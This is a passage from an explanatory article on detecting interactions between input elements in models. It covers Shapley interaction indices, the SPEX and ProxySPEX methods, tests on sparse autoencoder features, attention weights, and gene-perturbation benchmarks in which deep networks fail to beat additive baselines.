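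Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) applied the same test inside a language model in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal vector as a sum of learned features. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of the 16 most active features and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit an approximation and 128 to test it. The additive approximation explained most of the variation in many settings, but the typical share of variation it left unexplained was above zero in all 57. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features improved the predicted ranking of the subsets in all 18 settings where they tested this, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

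The size of the interactions depended on what counted as an element. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive approximation missed about 2 per cent of the variance when the elements were the learned features, and 12 per cent when Ma and colleagues described the same part of the vector with randomly rotated features.

### Removing elements and averaging mixed differences

To find out which elements interact, one can remove them one at a time and together, then compute the mixed difference. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model that sees only some of the last words gives the following scores for how positive the sentence is (the numbers are invented).

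| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −2 |
| impress | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 |
| never, impress | −2 |
| fails, impress | −3 |
| never, fails, impress | 4 |

The mixed difference of "never" and "fails" is 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4 without "impress" and 4 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 11 with it. The Shapley interaction index combines such values into one score. For elements x and y in a set of n, it is

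sum over all sets T of other elements of [t! (n − t − 2)! ÷ (n − 1)!] × [f(T, x, y) − f(T, x) − f(T, y) + f(T)]

where t is the number of elements in T and f(T, x) is the output when the model sees T and x. The second bracket is the mixed difference with T present, and the first is its weight. The weights add up to 1. With three elements, both weights are one half, so the score for "never" and "fails" is (4 + 11) ÷ 2 = 7.5.

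| Pair | Mixed difference without the third word | With the third word | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 4 | 11 | 7.5 | 6.33 |
| never, impress | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.67 |
| fails, impress | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.67 |

Two words can interact even when their score is near zero, because the score averages changes that can cancel out. For example, adding "never" changes the effect of "impress" from +2 to −1 when "fails" is absent, a change of −3, and from −1 to +3 when "fails" is present, a change of +4. The average of these changes is only 0.5.

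The last column uses another definition, the Shapley–Taylor index, and the two definitions differ even in sign. When the highest order considered is two, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair its own interaction of order two plus a third of the three-way interaction, which is 7 here. Together with the single effects of −1, −2 and 2, the pair scores add up to 4, the output for all three words. The Shapley interaction index adds half of the three-way interaction to every pair, so its scores do not add up to the output in this way. For single elements, a short list of reasonable requirements determines a unique score, the Shapley value, but *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the same requirements do not determine a unique score for interactions. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out several competing definitions, each with its own extra requirement. A reported interaction score should therefore include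 the name of the index.

Shapley values of single words do not show the interaction either. In the example they are 1.83 for "never", 0.83 for "fails" and 1.33 for "impress", all positive, although "never" and "fails" each lower the score on their own. Kang and colleagues describe the same result for methods that score single words, which give "never" and "fails" positive scores without showing that the two words are positive only together.

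### Fewer runs for long inputs

Computing an exact interaction score requires running the model on every subset of the elements, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n elements. Three elements take 8 runs, 20 take about a million, and 100 take more than 10³⁰. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) ran the model on every subset only for inputs of up to 25 elements.

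SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of elements, and the sign of a term depends on whether the number of masked elements in its group is even or odd. For a pair, the size of the term is a quarter of the mixed difference averaged over all ways of masking the other elements. The method then searches for the large terms:

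1. Choose the masks so that the 2ⁿ terms merge into 256 sums. If only about a hundred terms are large, many of the sums contain just one of them.
2. Repeat with slightly shifted masks. Each shift changes the sign of a term in a way that depends on which elements are in its group, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. The masks come from an error-correcting code, a technique for sending messages over noisy lines, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
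3. Subtract the terms found so far, which may leave other sums with only one large term, and search again.

SPEX needed about 31,000 runs for an input of 100 to 200 elements and 43,000 for an input of 1,000 to 2,000, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews, using words as the elements, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, using sentences as the elements. The table shows the fraction of the variance in the model's output that each approximation explains on new random masks, where 1 is perfect. Dashes mark cases where testing every pair or triple took too much computation.

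| Input | Additive | Up to pairs | Up to groups of three | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |

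On short HotpotQA inputs, the additive approximation explained only 38 per cent of the variance. Adding pairwise interactions raised this to 63 per cent, so the model clearly used interactions, including some among three or more sentences. For reviews of more than a thousand words, SPEX kept about 80 terms on average. Most of the large terms involved fewer than five elements, but Kang and colleagues configured the method to find groups of up to about five, so it would probably have missed larger ones.

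Other groups have also found that few interactions matter. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions were enough to closely reproduce a language model's output on all masked versions of an input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found most interactions close to zero.

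*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the successor to SPEX, also uses the finding that large interactions usually come with large lower-order ones. If a group of three words had a large term, its pairs usually did too. When a group was among the largest terms, on average more than 80 per cent of its subgroups with one fewer element were as well. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains a series of small decision trees to predict the outputs, and reads the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough, and the method needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for an equally good approximation.

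This saving depends on the regularity. At each step, a decision tree adds the element that most improves its prediction, but no single element improves the prediction of a parity. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on functions with a few interactions that aren't accompanied by lower-order ones. ProxySPEX may therefore miss the pure interactions that are also hardest to learn by gradient descent.

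They also used the method on the attention heads of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, switching off subsets of heads and measuring accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in later layers.

Thies and colleagues also train decision trees but calculate the interactions from them much faster. Their method, ProxySHAP, had a lower error than ProxySPEX on 54 datasets. An optional second step estimates the interactions that the trees missed. It helped for pairs in inputs of fewer than about 30 elements, but for larger inputs and interactions among three or more elements, its noise could outweigh the benefit.

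### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights can be read without extra runs, but a large weight between two words does not establish that the model uses an interaction between them. Detecting an interaction requires comparing outputs for several inputs, and a weight describes only one. Suppose each element always gives a weight of 0.9 to the next element and 0.1 to itself. Its output is 0.9 times the next element's value plus 0.1 times its own, which is additive, so there is no interaction despite the large weight. If all elements have the same value vector, the output does not depend on the weights at all.

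A model can use an interaction even when its attention weights are nearly equal. With equal weights, attention returns the average of the elements, and a decoder can compute the XOR of two bits from their average.

In Hessel and Lee's tests, the best model for predicting Reddit popularity combined a linear model with LXMERT, a transformer that has attention between words and image regions. Removing all interactions between text and image lowered its accuracy from 64.2 to 64.1. The same removal lowered the accuracy of this kind of transformer by 30 points on VQA 2.0, so the small drop on Reddit posts was not because it couldn't learn such interactions.

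### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing an element can create an input unlike anything in the training data. Kang and colleagues replaced words with a marker for unknown words, and their random masks hid about half of the words in a review. Hessel and Lee's test combines texts with images that never occurred together. The model's output on such inputs may result from their oddness rather than from anything it does with normal inputs. If two products always occur together in the training data, the test depends entirely on baskets with only one of them, and the data doesn't determine the right output for those baskets.

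Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, and the additive approximation then left a smaller share of the variance unexplained in eight of nine settings. Part of the measured interaction may therefore have come from the size of the intervention. But almost any smooth function looks more additive when the changes are small, so the result does not show that the original interactions were artefacts. Repeating a test with a different removal method at least shows which interactions depend on the method.

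### Changing two genes at once

In experiments on cells, researchers can measure all four conditions that a mixed difference requires: no change, a change to gene A, a change to gene B, and a change to both. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) uses such data to test whether neural networks can predict the effect of changing two genes together. The data came from an earlier experiment by another group, which increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells and measured the activity of 19,264 genes after each change.

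The additive baseline predicts

activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

for each measured gene, which amounts to setting the mixed difference to zero. It uses no data on pairs. Because the activities are logarithms, the baseline assumes that if A doubles a gene's activity and B triples it, both together raise it sixfold. Another baseline predicts no change from untreated cells.

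Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the networks on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs, repeating this for five random splits. They compared seven models. Five were foundation models, which other groups had pretrained on data from large numbers of cells. The publications for two of these, scGPT and scFoundation, reported success at predicting such changes. The other two models, GEARS and CPA, were designed for this kind of experiment. All seven had substantially higher error than the additive baseline on the 1,000 most active genes.

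Most of the data contained no interaction, so the additive baseline was hard to beat on average error. The researchers therefore also tested the interactions separately. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, they found 5,035, or 4 per cent, that differed from the additive prediction by more than noise would explain. They then ranked each model's predictions by how far they departed from the additive prediction and checked how many of the top ones were real interactions. No model did better than the no-change baseline.

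They sorted the interactions by direction. If A and B each raise a gene's activity, the interaction is buffering when their combined effect is smaller than the sum, synergistic when it is larger, and opposite when the two together lower the activity. The garlic and vanilla scores would count as opposite, since each ingredient raises the plain dish's score but both together lower it. Buffering occurred in 2.3 per cent of the measurements, synergy in 0.6 per cent and opposite effects in none. The networks predicted mostly buffering, and their rare predictions of synergy were seldom correct. Several made nearly the same predictions whichever genes were changed. For one pair of haemoglobin genes with strong individual effects, most models predicted almost no change.

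The results show that these networks had not learned the interactions between genes from their training data. That data contained only 62 pairs, which is a small number for learning interactions, and a larger set might give a different result. All the data on pairs also came from one experiment on cancer cells.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found a simple method that outperformed the best deep networks. *Systema*, published the same year, compared simple baselines with CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets and found them about equally accurate. Its baseline for two genes averages the two single-gene results instead of adding their effects. If a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 7 with A and 6 with B, the average is 6.5 and the additive prediction is 8. Averaging assumes strong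 buffering, so beating this baseline is not evidence that a model has learned interactions.

The question remains open. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that many benchmarks found no advantage for foundation models, while newer ones have identified measures on which these models do better. Some developers have adopted stricter comparisons, such as *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, which uses the linear baseline of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues for changes to gene activity. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method without neural networks was at least as accurate as deep ones on four datasets in a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to one stimulus.

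### Choosing the baseline and the data

To show that a model uses interactions, one should compare it with an additive baseline on data known to contain interactions. The baseline has to handle single elements well, or gains unrelated to interactions will look like evidence of them, as in the tweet sentiment task. Hessel and Lee recommend reporting the model's own additive approximation alongside a separately trained additive model. A no-change baseline is too weak, because a network that only adds up the effects of single elements could also beat it.

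When testing whether a model uses interactions, the choice of data matters as much as the baseline. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) estimated how much of the information behind the answers of 20 vision-language models came from the text alone and how much came only from text and image together. On three of six benchmarks, including the medical test PMC-VQA, more than 60 per cent came from the text alone. On the other three, including MMBench, the combination contributed more than the text alone. A high score on one of the first three benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model relates text to images.

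If interactions are rare, as in the gene data, the average error depends mostly on cases the additive baseline already gets right, so the score should cover the cases it gets wrong. It also helps to include a task that a model can solve only by using interactions. Hessel and Lee generated pairs of random vectors and asked whether their dot product was positive. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, got 99.6 per cent right when it could multiply inputs, while its additive approximation got 49.4 per cent, about chance.
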